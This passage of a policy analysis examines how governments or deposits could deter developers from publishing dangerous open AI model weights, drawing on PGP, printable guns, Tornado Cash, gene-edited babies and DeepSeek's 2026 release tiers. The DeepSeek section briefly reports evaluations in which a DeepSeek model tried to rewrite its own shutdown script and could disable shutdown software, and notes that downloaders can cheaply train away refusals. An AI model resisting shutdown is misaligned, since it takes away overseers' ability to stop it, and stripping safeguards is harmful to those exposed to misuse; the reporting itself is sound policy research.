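Weil (2024), by contrast, argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability is the most direct way to make developers account for the risks they impose on others. He was responding to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who think lawsuits should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. A complete shield from liability would leave the injured patients to bear the losses from a release they had no part in. Governments could instead reward the wider benefits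 of open models with grants or computing power.

The judgment-proof problem also weakens the case for a shield. A developer with 2 billion dollars already can't lose more than that, however much harm it does. A shield would therefore matter most to the richest companies, which are also the ones that liability is most likely to deter.

A liability shield that developers lose if they publish weights without running agreed tests could make releases safer, but only if developers fear being sued. If a developer would pay only $1.6 million to avoid the threat of a lawsuit, it will not spend $15 million on testing to keep the shield.

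## Earlier publications that governments tried to punish

There is no public record of a government punishing a developer for publishing weights, so some of the evidence on whether such a penalty would work has to come from other fields. Governments have pursued the people responsible for an encryption program, the plans for a plastic pistol, a service that hides cryptocurrency payments, and the birth of gene-edited children. Nobody could take back any of these, but some were much easier to repeat than others.

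### PGP encryption

Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that let ordinary people encrypt their email so strongly that governments would struggle to read it. US law at the time treated strong encryption as a munition and banned exporting it without a licence. The maximum penalty was ten years in prison and a $1 million fine.

Zimmermann rushed to release PGP in June 1991 because he feared that a bill before the Senate would lead to a ban on such programs. An acquaintance drove around the San Francisco area uploading copies from pay phones, hoping to spread the program before a court could order him to stop. PGP soon reached other countries. A federal power to block models might also lead developers to rush their releases, as Zimmermann did.

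Zimmermann maintained that he had not put PGP on the internet himself, according to IEEE's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* (1996). His lawyer, Philip Dubois, said in The Irish Times' *Zimmermann case dropped* that Zimmermann had given it to friends as a political statement. After an investigation of about three years, prosecutors closed the case on 11 January 1996 without charging anyone or explaining why. William Keane, the prosecutor in charge, warned people not to conclude that they could now export anything over the internet. Dubois gave supporters a similar warning in *Dubois' email followup to Zimmermann's reaction to the investigations end*. Simson Garfinkel, who had written a book about PGP, suggested in Associated Press' *AP story on PGP* (1996) that the government wanted to avoid the bad publicity of a trial but keep everyone scared.

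Software companies obeyed the export rule for years because they feared punishment, knew what the law forbade, and needed to sell their products abroad legally. Netscape offered Americans a browser with strong encryption but gave most foreign customers a version with 40-bit keys. In 1995, a French student broke one of these keys in eight days using about 120 computers. Lotus also weakened the foreign version of its Notes software. The rule left these companies' foreign customers with poor security.

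The government's attempt to punish the release of PGP did not deter volunteers. MIT Press printed the program's source code as a book in 1995, because the government was reluctant to apply the export rules to books. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned thousands of printed pages of a newer version and turned them back into a working program. Zimmermann became a hero to many programmers and started a company, which the security firm Network Associates bought in the late 1990s (Fisher, 2003, *A New Era for PGP*). In January 2000 the government largely gave up and let people publish encryption source code online without a licence.

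### Bernstein and restraint before publication

While prosecutors were still investigating Zimmermann, Daniel Bernstein challenged the export rules in court. As a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, he had written an encryption algorithm called Snuffle. According to Lawfare, the State Department refused to let him publish either the source code or the academic paper describing the algorithm.

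Bernstein sued in 1995. The district court held that source code is speech under the First Amendment, and that requiring Bernstein to get a licence before publishing was an unconstitutional "prior restraint", a rule or order that blocks speech before it happens. A panel of the appeals court agreed by two votes to one in May 1999. The court then withdrew that decision so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before they did. *Bernstein v. United States* is therefore a weaker precedent than its fame suggests, though another appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code.

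American courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional, but they are more willing to let the government punish people after they publish. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop two newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, but some justices in the majority suggested that the government might still be able to prosecute the newspapers. In 1993 the Court let the government seize the businesses of a man convicted of selling obscene material. It reasoned that the seizure was not a prior restraint because he remained free to open another shop.

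This distinction favours penalties over licences. A law that fined a developer for publishing a dangerous model would avoid the presumption against prior restraints. Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release, so it would have to overcome that presumption if courts decided that weights are speech. But if the weights were fully protected speech, even a fine would be unconstitutional unless the government had a very strong reason for it and no less restrictive way to achieve the same goal.

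The preference for punishing publication afterwards, rather than blocking it beforehand, also suits irreversible releases poorly. Waiting lets a jury judge what a publication actually did and avoids suppressing speech that would have done no harm. That is a good reason to wait when the damage is limited, but a jury cannot get the weights back. In 1979 a federal judge stopped the magazine The Progressive from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, because he thought that wrongly allowing it could end in nuclear war. The ban lasted about six months, and the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. A ban on one model's weights would likewise lose its point once another developer published an equally good model.

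### Printable guns

On 5 May 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas group led by Cody Wilson, published online plans for the Liberator, a pistol made almost entirely with a 3D printer. On 8 May the State Department demanded that the group remove them and nine other files for gun parts. According to *3-D Printing and Firearms Revisited*, the department alleged that posting the files amounted to exporting "technical data" about weapons, under the same body of law that prosecutors had considered using against Zimmermann.

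Wilson complied, but people had already downloaded the plans more than 100,000 times in two days. "I mean, we win," he told Popular Science (2013). Drew Prindle of Digital Trends found more than 2,000 computers offering the file through The Pirate Bay, a site outside the State Department's reach. The download count is weak evidence of how many guns existed, and Motherboard's *After 100000 downloads State Department orders 3D printed gun files taken* reported no sign that people were printing them.

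Wilson himself gave in to the State Department's threat. His group kept the files off its site for five years and sued for the right to put them back. In 2016 an appeals court refused, by two votes to one, to let the group publish while the case went on. The majority worried that anything published in the meantime would stay online forever, making an eventual government victory worthless. They did not decide whether the files were speech. This is one of the few American decisions in which judges gave such weight to the fact that nobody can recall a file, and a government lawyer defending a temporary order against a release of weights would certainly cite it.

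In 2018 the Trump administration settled with Wilson's group, agreed to let him publish the files and paid nearly 40,000 dollars of the group's legal costs. The files went back up in late July, but a few days later a judge in Seattle blocked the settlement at the request of several states. The order covered only online publication, so Wilson began selling the plans on USB drives. In 2020 responsibility for most guns moved to the Commerce Department. The Seattle judge issued a second order that March to stop the gun files from moving with the rest, but an appeals court overturned it in 2021. Commerce still requires a licence to post files ready to feed into a printer.

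The government had shown that it could silence a group with a name and an address, but other designers kept working and avoided giving either. Deterrence Dispensed, a loose network whose name plays on that of Wilson's group, formed in 2019, and its members mostly used pseudonyms. In March 2020 one of them released the FGC-9, a semi-automatic gun that is far better than the Liberator and that people can build without any part that European law restricts.

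An AI laboratory would find it hard to stay anonymous the way the gun designers did, because training a frontier model takes investors, staff and a great deal of rented hardware. But people who remove a published model's safeguards and upload the result can easily stay anonymous.

### Whether weights are speech

No American appeals court has decided whether the First Amendment protects model weights. People who oppose protection usually begin by pointing out that nobody can read billions of numbers and learn from them, as a programmer can with Bernstein's program, Snuffle, and that no person chose the numbers one by one. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that weights generally express nothing, so a law against distributing dangerous ones would restrict them because of what they do, and that courts have repeatedly upheld such restrictions even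 on source code.

The best-known example involves DeCSS, a program that unlocked films on DVD. In 2001 an appeals court accepted that the program was speech but upheld an order forbidding a hacker magazine to post it, because the order targeted what the program did. DeCSS spread anyway, and people printed it on T-shirts.

Another Lawfare article takes the opposing view that language models are models of expressive activity, or "pure speech", and deserve the strongest protection. It concedes that this is contestable and that AI systems could still be regulated. Gomes also regards free speech as a real limit on officials, and holds that courts have consistently treated code as protected expression. That is broadly right for source code, but the DeCSS ruling shows that a court can call a program speech and still ban people from posting it. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI, argues in *The Once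 and Future Fable 5* that code is technically speech, but so are many other things that governments regulate.

A court that followed the DeCSS ruling would ask whether a law against releasing model weights served an important purpose unrelated to what anyone was expressing, and whether it restricted much more speech than necessary. A ban that applied only to models that can carry out serious cyberattacks in tests would have a reasonable chance of being upheld. A ban on models that write extremist propaganda would be much less likely to be upheld, because the government would be objecting to what the models write.

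Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, concludes that the Supreme Court's rulings leave the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech, but would build First Amendment protections into any licensing system regardless. The Supreme Court set out such protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a board whose approval cinemas needed before showing a film. The censor must decide quickly, and to stop a film it must go to court and prove that it has good grounds.

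For weights, that would mean a deadline for the licensing office, clear standards for refusing a release, and a judge who makes the government show that the model is dangerous. These safeguards would give the system a better chance of surviving if courts later ruled that weights are speech. If courts ruled that weights are not speech, the government would have spent only a little extra effort on fairness.

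The deadline is the difficult part. If a film board misses its deadline and the cinema shows the film, the authorities can still stop later screenings. If an office reviewing a frontier model misses its deadline and the weights are released, no one can recall them, and the office may have very few people who can test the model. A longer deadline would help the office but make the law easier to challenge. Congress has not passed the MONITOR Act, so the question is hypothetical for now. After the Commerce Department's June order against two of its models, Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair and transparent statutory process, according to Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026).

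Most of this protects American developers. In 2020 the Supreme Court held that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights, so Moonshot could not invoke the amendment on its own behalf if the US penalised it for publishing from Beijing. Americans who wanted the model could, because the Court has recognised a right to receive foreign publications. The First Amendment therefore restricts the US government least when it penalises developers abroad, from which it would also find it hardest to collect.

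### Tornado Cash

The penalty in the Tornado Cash case was different because it threatened the program's users as well as its publishers. Payments on Ethereum, a large cryptocurrency network, are public. Liberty Street Economics, a blog of the New York Federal Reserve, describes Tornado Cash as a set of programs on that network that make payments private. Users pay into a common pool and later withdraw to a new address, so an observer cannot easily tell whose money is whose. The creators of Tornado Cash launched it in 2019 and the next year gave up the power to change its main programs, which have run by themselves ever since.

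In August 2022 the US Treasury put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list, which made it illegal for Americans to use. Willkie (2025), a law firm, reports the government's finding that people had laundered more than $7 billion through it, including $455 million stolen by Lazarus, a North Korean hacking group. GitHub took down the source code and suspended the developers' accounts. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, soon reposted the code for teaching and research. The Treasury then clarified that publishing the code was legal, and GitHub restored it.

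Deposits to Tornado Cash fell by 68 per cent in the 30 days after the sanctions, according to figures from the analytics firm Chainalysis in Blockworks' *OFAC Sanctions’ Impact on Crypto Crime a Mixed Bag, Chainalysis Finds*. The drop probably overstates the effect of the sanctions, because a single theft had supplied about two thirds of the stolen money that reached Tornado Cash in the two months before them.

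The longer-term effects of the sanctions were mixed. They could not switch off Tornado Cash, but they made it slower and less popular. *Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024) found an immediate and lasting fall in transaction volume and user diversity. But net flows into most of the pools later recovered to above their earlier level, according to the summary in Willkie's *New York Federal Reserve issues report on the impact of Tornado Cash* (2024). Axios' *Sanctions have slowed Tornado Cash, but usage is rising* (2024) reports that the operators who add transactions to the Ethereum network became less willing to process payments from Tornado Cash.

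In November 2024 an appeals court ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its powers by sanctioning Tornado Cash. The law allows the Treasury to block property, and 600 Camp's *What is "property"?* (2024) explains that the court did not consider the program property because nobody, including its creators, could change or remove it, so nobody could own it. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025. Tornado Cash's volume has since reached a record, according to DL News' *Tornado Cash dev Roman Storm faces retrial*, though about 400 million dollars of it came from wallets associated with a single entrepreneur.

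This ruling would not protect an AI company. The Treasury could block Moonshot's bank accounts and contracts, for example, regardless of how a court ruled on weights stored on other people's computers.

Legal action over Tornado Cash has affected its developers far more than the program. A Dutch court sentenced Alexey Pertsev to more than five years in prison for money laundering in May 2024. In August 2025, a New York jury convicted his co-founder Roman Storm on a money-transmission charge but deadlocked on the more serious charges of money laundering and evading sanctions. The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026) reports that prosecutors will retry him on those two charges, which carry up to 40 years in prison. When the judge set the April 2027 date in August 2026, she had still not ruled on the request for an acquittal that Storm had made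 almost a year earlier.

Storm wrote that the case was "about setting an example", and there are some signs that the example has worked. In June 2024, a few weeks after US prosecutors arrested the developers of another mixing service, Samourai Wallet, the company behind the rival Wasabi Wallet shut down the server that coordinated its users' payments. Others began building services that try to keep stolen money out. But the Wasabi software stayed online, and other people ran their own servers for it. Prosecutors had mostly frightened people who operated a service and earned money from it, and Storm's prosecutors also stressed that he ran Tornado Cash as a business. A developer that only uploads weights would be in a safer position than one that also hosts the model, which is the opposite of what a government trying to discourage open releases would want.

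The cases may change the law in developers' favour. Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm fights for acquittal in court* mentions a February 2026 bill to protect software developers from criminal prosecution. It also quotes an industry group's warning that Storm's conviction would let the government prosecute any developer whose code a stranger misuses.

Unlike a language model, Tornado Cash becomes less useful to criminals when honest users leave, because it hides each payment among other people's payments. If the US banned Kimi K3, American companies would stop using it, but a criminal's copy would work as well as before.

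### Gene-edited babies

The harshest treatment by a publisher's own government came in China. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. He had tried to disable a gene called CCR5 to make them resistant to HIV. A third edited child was born the next year. The children may pass the changes to their own children.

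Scientists around the world, including many in China, condemned the experiment, and He Jiankui's university dismissed him. On 30 December 2019 a Shenzhen court convicted him of practising medicine illegally and sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan, about 430,000 dollars. Two colleagues received shorter sentences and smaller fines. The case took 13 months. In 2021 China made implanting an edited embryo a specific crime, punishable by up to seven years in prison.

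Other scientists did hold back. Denis Rebrikov, a Russian biologist, said in 2019 that he wanted to implant edited embryos too, but Russia's health ministry called the idea premature and he is not known to have gone ahead. No report of another edited baby had been confirmed by the end of 2025. This is the best record of the four cases, although it is hard to say how much of it is due to He Jiankui's punishment.

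Several other things discouraged imitators. Experiments published in 2020 showed that the editing method could cause embryos to lose large pieces of chromosomes. Most couples who carry a genetic disease can already avoid passing it on by testing embryos and choosing a healthy one, so there was little medical reason to take the risk. Many countries also banned the procedure. Researchers may have feared scientific disgrace as much as prison, whereas AI developers usually gain admirers when they publish weights.

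The effect may also be wearing off. He Jiankui left prison in 2022 and soon returned to gene-editing research. In 2025 American start-ups, including Preventive, raised money to study embryo editing, though Preventive said it would first have to show that the method was safe. The prospect of profit seems to have revived interest in a field that many scientists had avoided.

China had little to lose by jailing He, who had embarrassed it abroad. It has just as much power over its open-weight developers but far less reason to punish them, because they bring it prestige.

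### How hard it is to do again

| Release | What it took to make | What a stranger could do with it afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| PGP | One main programmer and a home computer | Copy and improve it |
| Liberator pistol | A small group and a 3D printer | Copy the plans and print one |
| Tornado Cash | A few programmers | Use it, or start another with the same code |
| Gene-edited babies | A laboratory, fertility doctors and willing parents | Nothing, without similar resources |
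| Frontier open-weight model | Thousands of chips and a large team | Run it and retrain it cheaply |

The failures to stop PGP and printable guns are weak evidence that penalties on AI developers would fail, because training a frontier model takes far more money and hardware than writing a program. Anyone in the world with a computer and enough mathematics could write encryption software, and the US government failed to stop them. At most a few dozen organisations can train a model near the frontier, and officials know who nearly all of them are. These laboratories have more in common with Netscape, which had products to sell and obeyed the export rules for years, or with He Jiankui, who could not work without a clinic.

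A model resembles PGP much more closely after its release, because altering a published model costs so little. Penalties for altering and re-uploading a model would therefore have to reach thousands of people, some of them anonymous, and would probably work no better than the attempts to suppress gun files.

The number of organisations that can train a model of a given ability also grows as chips and methods improve. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019 because it feared misuse, and a hobbyist can now train a comparable model on a rented server. A penalty for publishing models of a given ability is most likely to work in the first year or two, while the few laboratories that can train them still have a lot to lose.

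## DeepSeek's release conditions and the power of a developer's own government

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of a policy that sets conditions for releasing the weights of its most capable future models. No government had publicly threatened to punish DeepSeek for a release, and the company describes itself as committed to open source. By early December it had promised restraint but had not yet withheld a model under the policy.

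### Three tiers

DeepSeek offers its models as a hosted service and as free downloads. It will now approve the two separately, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), so a model it clears for its website may not qualify for download. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological dangers, harmful manipulation such as mass deception, and loss of human control over AI. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) explains that DeepSeek will classify a model separately in each area. A model with unremarkable overall scores could still be the best available at hacking.

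| Tier | The model's ability in a risk area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | A red-line analysis, strict safeguards, consideration of a staged release, and approval by an ethics committee |
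| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | A red-line analysis that shows a documented safety margin, and approval by the committee |

A red line is a level of risk that DeepSeek considers unacceptable. The safety margin is the distance between that line and the risk that remains after safeguards. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) gives the fullest account of how DeepSeek estimates the risk. The company considers the severity and likelihood of each harm, the uncertainty of the estimate, what the model adds to existing dangers, and how these additions accumulate. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, switch to another version or remove dangerous capabilities, according to *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (凤凰网, 2026).

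Before publishing any weights, DeepSeek will test the model without the filters that protect its hosted service, because those filters stay on its servers. ChinaTechNews reports that in an outside evaluation, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 12 per cent of the time with the filters on and 40 per cent without them. But someone who downloads the weights can also cheaply train away the model's own refusals, so a test that removes only the filters will understate what a determined criminal could do.

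The ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* reports that they come from management and the security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and that the committee may invite outside experts. DeepSeek also requires the teams that evaluate safety to be independent of those that manage releases. That separation is useful, but the committee includes managers and product staff, who may have the most to gain from a release.

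### How much DeepSeek gave up

The limits loosen whenever another developer publishes a stronger model. Suppose DeepSeek finishes a model that is slightly better at hacking than any open-weight model, which puts it in L2. If Moonshot publishes an even better one a month later, DeepSeek's model drops to L1 and can be released under the ordinary procedure. This makes sense if only what each release adds matters, but a few competing developers could raise the capabilities of open-weight models step by step, each adding very little. DeepSeek's record of accumulated risk is presumably meant to catch this, although there is no reported limit on how much may accumulate.

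The condition for L3 is much stricter but will seldom apply. As long as open-weight models trail the leading closed ones by some months, a new DeepSeek model will normally be in L2 at most. If DeepSeek caught up in one area and held the model back, the model would fall to L2 as soon as the closed models moved ahead again. In practice the policy may delay a few releases by some months, so DeepSeek would not have needed much pressure to adopt it.

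DeepSeek also makes most of the decisions itself. It relies on expert judgment instead of numerical limits and has not promised to publish its full analysis of the safety margin. Outsiders would have trouble telling a careful analysis from a convenient one. The model card, a public description that accompanies each release, will have to state that DeepSeek assessed the model, summarize the results and give reasons for the release. People could at least notice if that information were missing or implausible.

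None of the detailed accounts of the policy mentions a penalty for breaking it. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, doubts that companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests. DeepSeek's history supports that doubt. DeepSeek and other Chinese companies made voluntary safety commitments in December 2024 (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The next month, DeepSeek published R1, which did very badly in Cisco's safety tests.

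### Why DeepSeek might have accepted limits

DeepSeek's stated reason is that a growing body of research suggests frontier models may already be capable of causing systemic harm, as 每日经济新闻's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026) reports. Some evidence suggests that this concern is sincere. In October a Chinese safety group found that DeepSeek's latest model had stronger controls than earlier versions but could still disable software meant to shut it down, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026). DeepSeek also commissioned the outside evaluation that found the shutdown problem in November. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) explains that DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings and agreed the fee in advance. A company that cared only about appearances would probably have kept more control. The November results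 probably did not prompt the policy, though, because they came out only about a week before it.

American developers were becoming more cautious too. 刘 reports that OpenAI had paused some internal training to meet its safety standards and that Anthropic had postponed training its next model from November to January. DeepSeek may simply have wanted to avoid looking careless by comparison.

Since December 2023, China has required companies that do ethically sensitive AI research to have a science and technology ethics committee with at least seven members and a chair. DeepSeek's ethics committee has the same minimum size and almost the same name, which suggests that DeepSeek designed it partly to satisfy this rule. However, the rule also calls for members from outside the organisation, and DeepSeek seems to invite outsiders only when it needs them. The rule does not require committees to restrict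 the release of weights.

DeepSeek may also have been preparing for stricter Chinese rules. On 3 November China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (November 2026). A developer that expects a law has good reason to show officials workable rules of its own first. There is no public evidence that any official asked DeepSeek to do so.

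The European Union's influence is easier to see in the document. The code of practice under the AI Act lists four systemic risks that developers must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. DeepSeek's list is nearly identical. Under the code, developers should also leave a safety margin when judging whether a risk is acceptable, and publish a summary of their safety framework where this helps reduce risk. DeepSeek called its document a "policy summary". DeepSeek very likely had the European code in mind, though some of the overlap could have come from a Chinese risk framework it also drew on, by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which covers similar dangers.

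DeepSeek may have written the policy mainly to win customers, since European businesses can more easily justify using a model whose maker follows a familiar safety procedure. Fear of a European fine is a less plausible motive, because a fine would be hard to collect from a company with few assets in Europe.

Investors could have wanted limits for a similar reason. On 19 November, Yicai, the Chinese business news service that published 刘's article, ran a headline about a DeepSeek funding round of around 100 billion yuan from 31 investors that left the founder, Liang Wenfeng, in control. New investors generally prefer a company that regulators are unlikely to punish. They may also want it to charge for its best models instead of giving them away, which DeepSeek could do by keeping an L3 model on its own servers. Only the timing supports this explanation, and Liang's continued control counts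 against it.

American restrictions explain very little about DeepSeek's release conditions. The US government's stalled plan to blacklist DeepSeek was based on alleged military ties, and the November rule on overseas chips applies whether or not a developer publishes weights. At most, DeepSeek might have hoped that a safety policy would make Congress or the White House less likely to ban Chinese open models.

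The US and China also held talks on AI safety that autumn, as they had in Geneva in May 2024. Before the talks, Washington wanted to discuss cooperation on monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks, according to a Reuters report cited in Deccan Chronicle's *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that in September the two sides discussed AI for the first time within their regular trade negotiations. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes a proposed system through which the two countries would notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. By 26 September the two governments had agreed on a channel for AI incidents and a further round of talks in November, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

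The announced agreement does not mention open weights. It might still have influenced DeepSeek indirectly, because the Chinese government had just agreed to discuss AI incidents and would be embarrassed if criminals used a Chinese model to cause one. Officials could have passed that concern on to developers, but this is speculation.

Of these explanations, existing and expected rules in China and Europe account for the most detail in the policy, namely the committee, the list of risks and the safety margin. They explain less well why DeepSeek is willing to hold back a model. That willingness seems to owe at least as much to real concern about the risks and to how little DeepSeek gives up by making the promise.

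### What Beijing could do to a developer

Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, has no doubt that the Chinese government can stop a company from releasing weights, "whether through legal or other means". The government's formal powers were mostly designed for other purposes.

| Power | What officials can do | How well it fits a release of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Service registration | Refuse or withdraw permission to offer a generative AI service to the Chinese public | It covers the hosted service, so officials would be punishing the release indirectly |
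| Algorithm filing | Require details of algorithms that could influence public opinion | It mainly gives officials information and an occasion to ask for changes |
| Export control law | Require a licence to send controlled technology abroad | It could cover an upload directly if officials added weights to the controlled items |
| Control over executives and staff | Question them, investigate them or stop them from travelling | It needs no rule about weights |
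| Control over funding | Withdraw subsidies, use state shareholdings or block a share listing | It needs no rule about weights |

China's 2023 rules on generative AI exempt organisations that develop a model without offering it to the public there. A laboratory that only uploaded weights for foreigners could therefore argue that it did not have to register. Few developers would rely on that argument, because most also want to sell a hosted service in China, which requires official approval.

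Export control is the area of Chinese law that best fits the release of model weights. China's 2020 law lets the government control an item that is not yet on its lists for up to two years, so officials could act against a particular kind of model without waiting for new legislation. The ordinary fine for exporting without a licence depends on revenue from the export, but if there is none, as with a free download, the maximum is 5 million yuan, or about 700,000 dollars. That would not deter a large developer, but officials can also suspend its business, and serious violations can be crimes. The Commerce Ministry has already used technology-export rules to examine an AI company, beginning a review in January 2026 of whether Meta's purchase of Manus, a maker of AI agents founded in China, complied with them.

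Officials also have less formal ways to influence a developer. *Red Open Source* (Tomek, 2025) lists subsidies, state shareholdings and barriers to market entry among the state's tools for steering model developers. The Information reported in March 2025 that some DeepSeek employees could not travel abroad freely and that provincial officials were screening potential investors before they could meet the company's leaders. Officials with this much control can probably also discourage a release in a private conversation.

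The ride-hailing company Didi shows what can happen to a firm that ignores such advice. It listed its shares in New York in June 2021, although China's internet regulator had reportedly suggested that it wait. Within a week, officials ordered app stores to remove Didi's app. A year later they fined the company 8 billion yuan, about 1.2 billion dollars. They said the fine was for mishandling data, and they never formally punished Didi for the listing.

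Suppose a developer stands to gain 400 million dollars by publishing, as in the earlier examples, and would face a fine like Didi's a year later if punished. With *d* at 0.8, the fine would deter the developer if it thought the chance of punishment was above about 42 per cent. If it expected punishment to also include losing 2 billion dollars of domestic business almost immediately, a chance of about 14 per cent would be enough.

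A foreign government can usually withhold only what its own companies supply, or seize property within its reach. A home government can act against the developer's staff, offices, servers and bank accounts before anyone uploads the weights. Beijing is also better placed than Washington to make a conditional threat. A Chinese developer may suspect that the US will try to weaken it whatever it does, but it has little reason to think that Beijing wants it to fail, so it can believe that holding back will protect it. Beijing would still have to make its wishes known before the release.

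### Encouragement and control

The Chinese government has mostly encouraged open release so far. *开源大模型DeepSeek 实现三个“首次* (2025), a policy brief hosted by the Commerce Ministry, urged China to take advantage of the open-source trend after DeepSeek's success. Meinhardt and Nong (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, find that state support contributed substantially to the growth of Chinese open-weight models but may not continue. In July 2026 Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries should "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing".

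Some observers read that line as a decision in favour of open weights. Webster disagrees, because Xi also called for security and controllability and ended by urging better measures against loss of control. The phrase about open source comes from a 2017 government plan, which predates today's language models. On this reading, the government wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them.

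Official warnings about the dangers grew stronger in November. Besides the planning agency's promise of legislation, the Communist Party's theory journal published an essay warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival (Qiushi's *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*). Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on existential risk in an outlet that authoritative, according to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (November 2026). Neither the essay nor the planning agency's statement prohibits publishing weights.

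Webster infers from the Chinese government's inaction that it did not consider the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. He doubts that fear of dissidents will lead to a crackdown, because strong models need expensive hardware and the state already monitors the platforms dissidents would need to reach people. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are more likely to prompt one. If he is right, the gap in hacking ability between open and closed models affects Beijing's policy as well as DeepSeek's own tiers, and both could become stricter as the gap closes.

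### What the promise can show

The public record of DeepSeek's decision would look much the same whether Beijing had quietly warned the company, DeepSeek had guessed what officials wanted, or it had not thought about punishment at all. In the first two cases, an unannounced penalty would have deterred it. In the third, *G* might be too small to make publishing attractive, since a model as good as the best closed ones could earn a lot as a hosted service. DeepSeek would then keep the weights private even if *p* were zero.

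The behaviour of other Chinese developers could help to distinguish between these possibilities. If Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba all adopted similar tiers within a few weeks, a common instruction from officials would be more likely, although they might also be copying DeepSeek or preparing for the same European rules. If DeepSeek remained alone, its own views or finances would be a better explanation. DeepSeek's handling of an L3 model would be even more informative. Publishing it with a vague assurance about safety margins would suggest that the company feared neither officials nor critics. Withholding it while struggling to serve customers would mean giving up a real gain, which is hard to explain by commercial interest alone. Even then, outsiders could not tell whether the company was acting out of fear or conviction without some record of what officials had told it.

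## Penalties arranged before release

A government or a group of companies could attach a penalty in advance to a promise like DeepSeek's, by taking a deposit, agreeing on a fixed payment or passing a law that imposes a sanction automatically. A developer would then have less reason to hope that nobody will bother to punish it once the weights are out. These methods are only proposals for open weights, though other industries have used some of them for decades.

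### Deposits

The idea comes from environmental economics. In *A flexible assurance bonding system for improved environmental management*, Costanza and Perrings (1990) proposed that a company starting a risky activity should post a bond equal to the best estimate of the largest damage it might do. The money would earn interest in escrow, and the company would get it back only by proving that the damage had not happened and would not happen. Otherwise the bond would pay for repairs and compensate victims.

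Part of the aim was to encourage research. Perrings (1989), in *Environmental bonds and environmental research in innovative activities*, had argued that companies have little incentive to look for the future harms of an unprecedented activity. A company has a good reason to study those harms if its money stays locked up until the doubts about them are settled.

In this form, a bond would work poorly for open weights. Copies last indefinitely, so a developer could never prove that nobody will misuse one, and the largest plausible damage might run to hundreds of billions of dollars. A narrower deposit would be more practical. The developer would pay it before training finishes and forfeit it by publishing a model that a reviewer had not cleared. The holder of the deposit would only have to show that the developer had published the weights, which is usually obvious.

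A deposit also avoids the problem of collecting a fine. *Decentralized & Collaborative AI on Blockchain* (2019) explains that a contract enforced by software cannot force a user to pay a fine, so many systems take a deposit that users reclaim by obeying the rules. A foreign court has much the same difficulty making a Chinese laboratory pay.

American experience with bonds is fairly encouraging. *Financial Responsibility for Environmental Obligations* (Boyd, 2001) reviewed rules that make potential polluters show they can pay for future damage, and concluded that they had significantly improved cost recovery, deterrence and enforcement. The rules' weak point was that they let companies rely on their own accounts or a corporate guarantee instead of setting money aside.

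### Who could post 500 million dollars

In the earlier examples, publishing was worth 400 million dollars more to the developer than its best alternative. If publishing carries an 80 per cent chance of forfeiting the deposit, the deposit must exceed 400 million ÷ 0.8, or 500 million dollars, to deter the developer. A delay in imposing the penalty hardly matters, because the developer has already handed over the money.

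| Chance of forfeiting if it publishes | Chance of forfeiting if it does not | Deposit needed (million dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0 | about 421 |
| 80% | 0 | 500 |
| 80% | 10% | about 571 |
| 50% | 0 | 800 |

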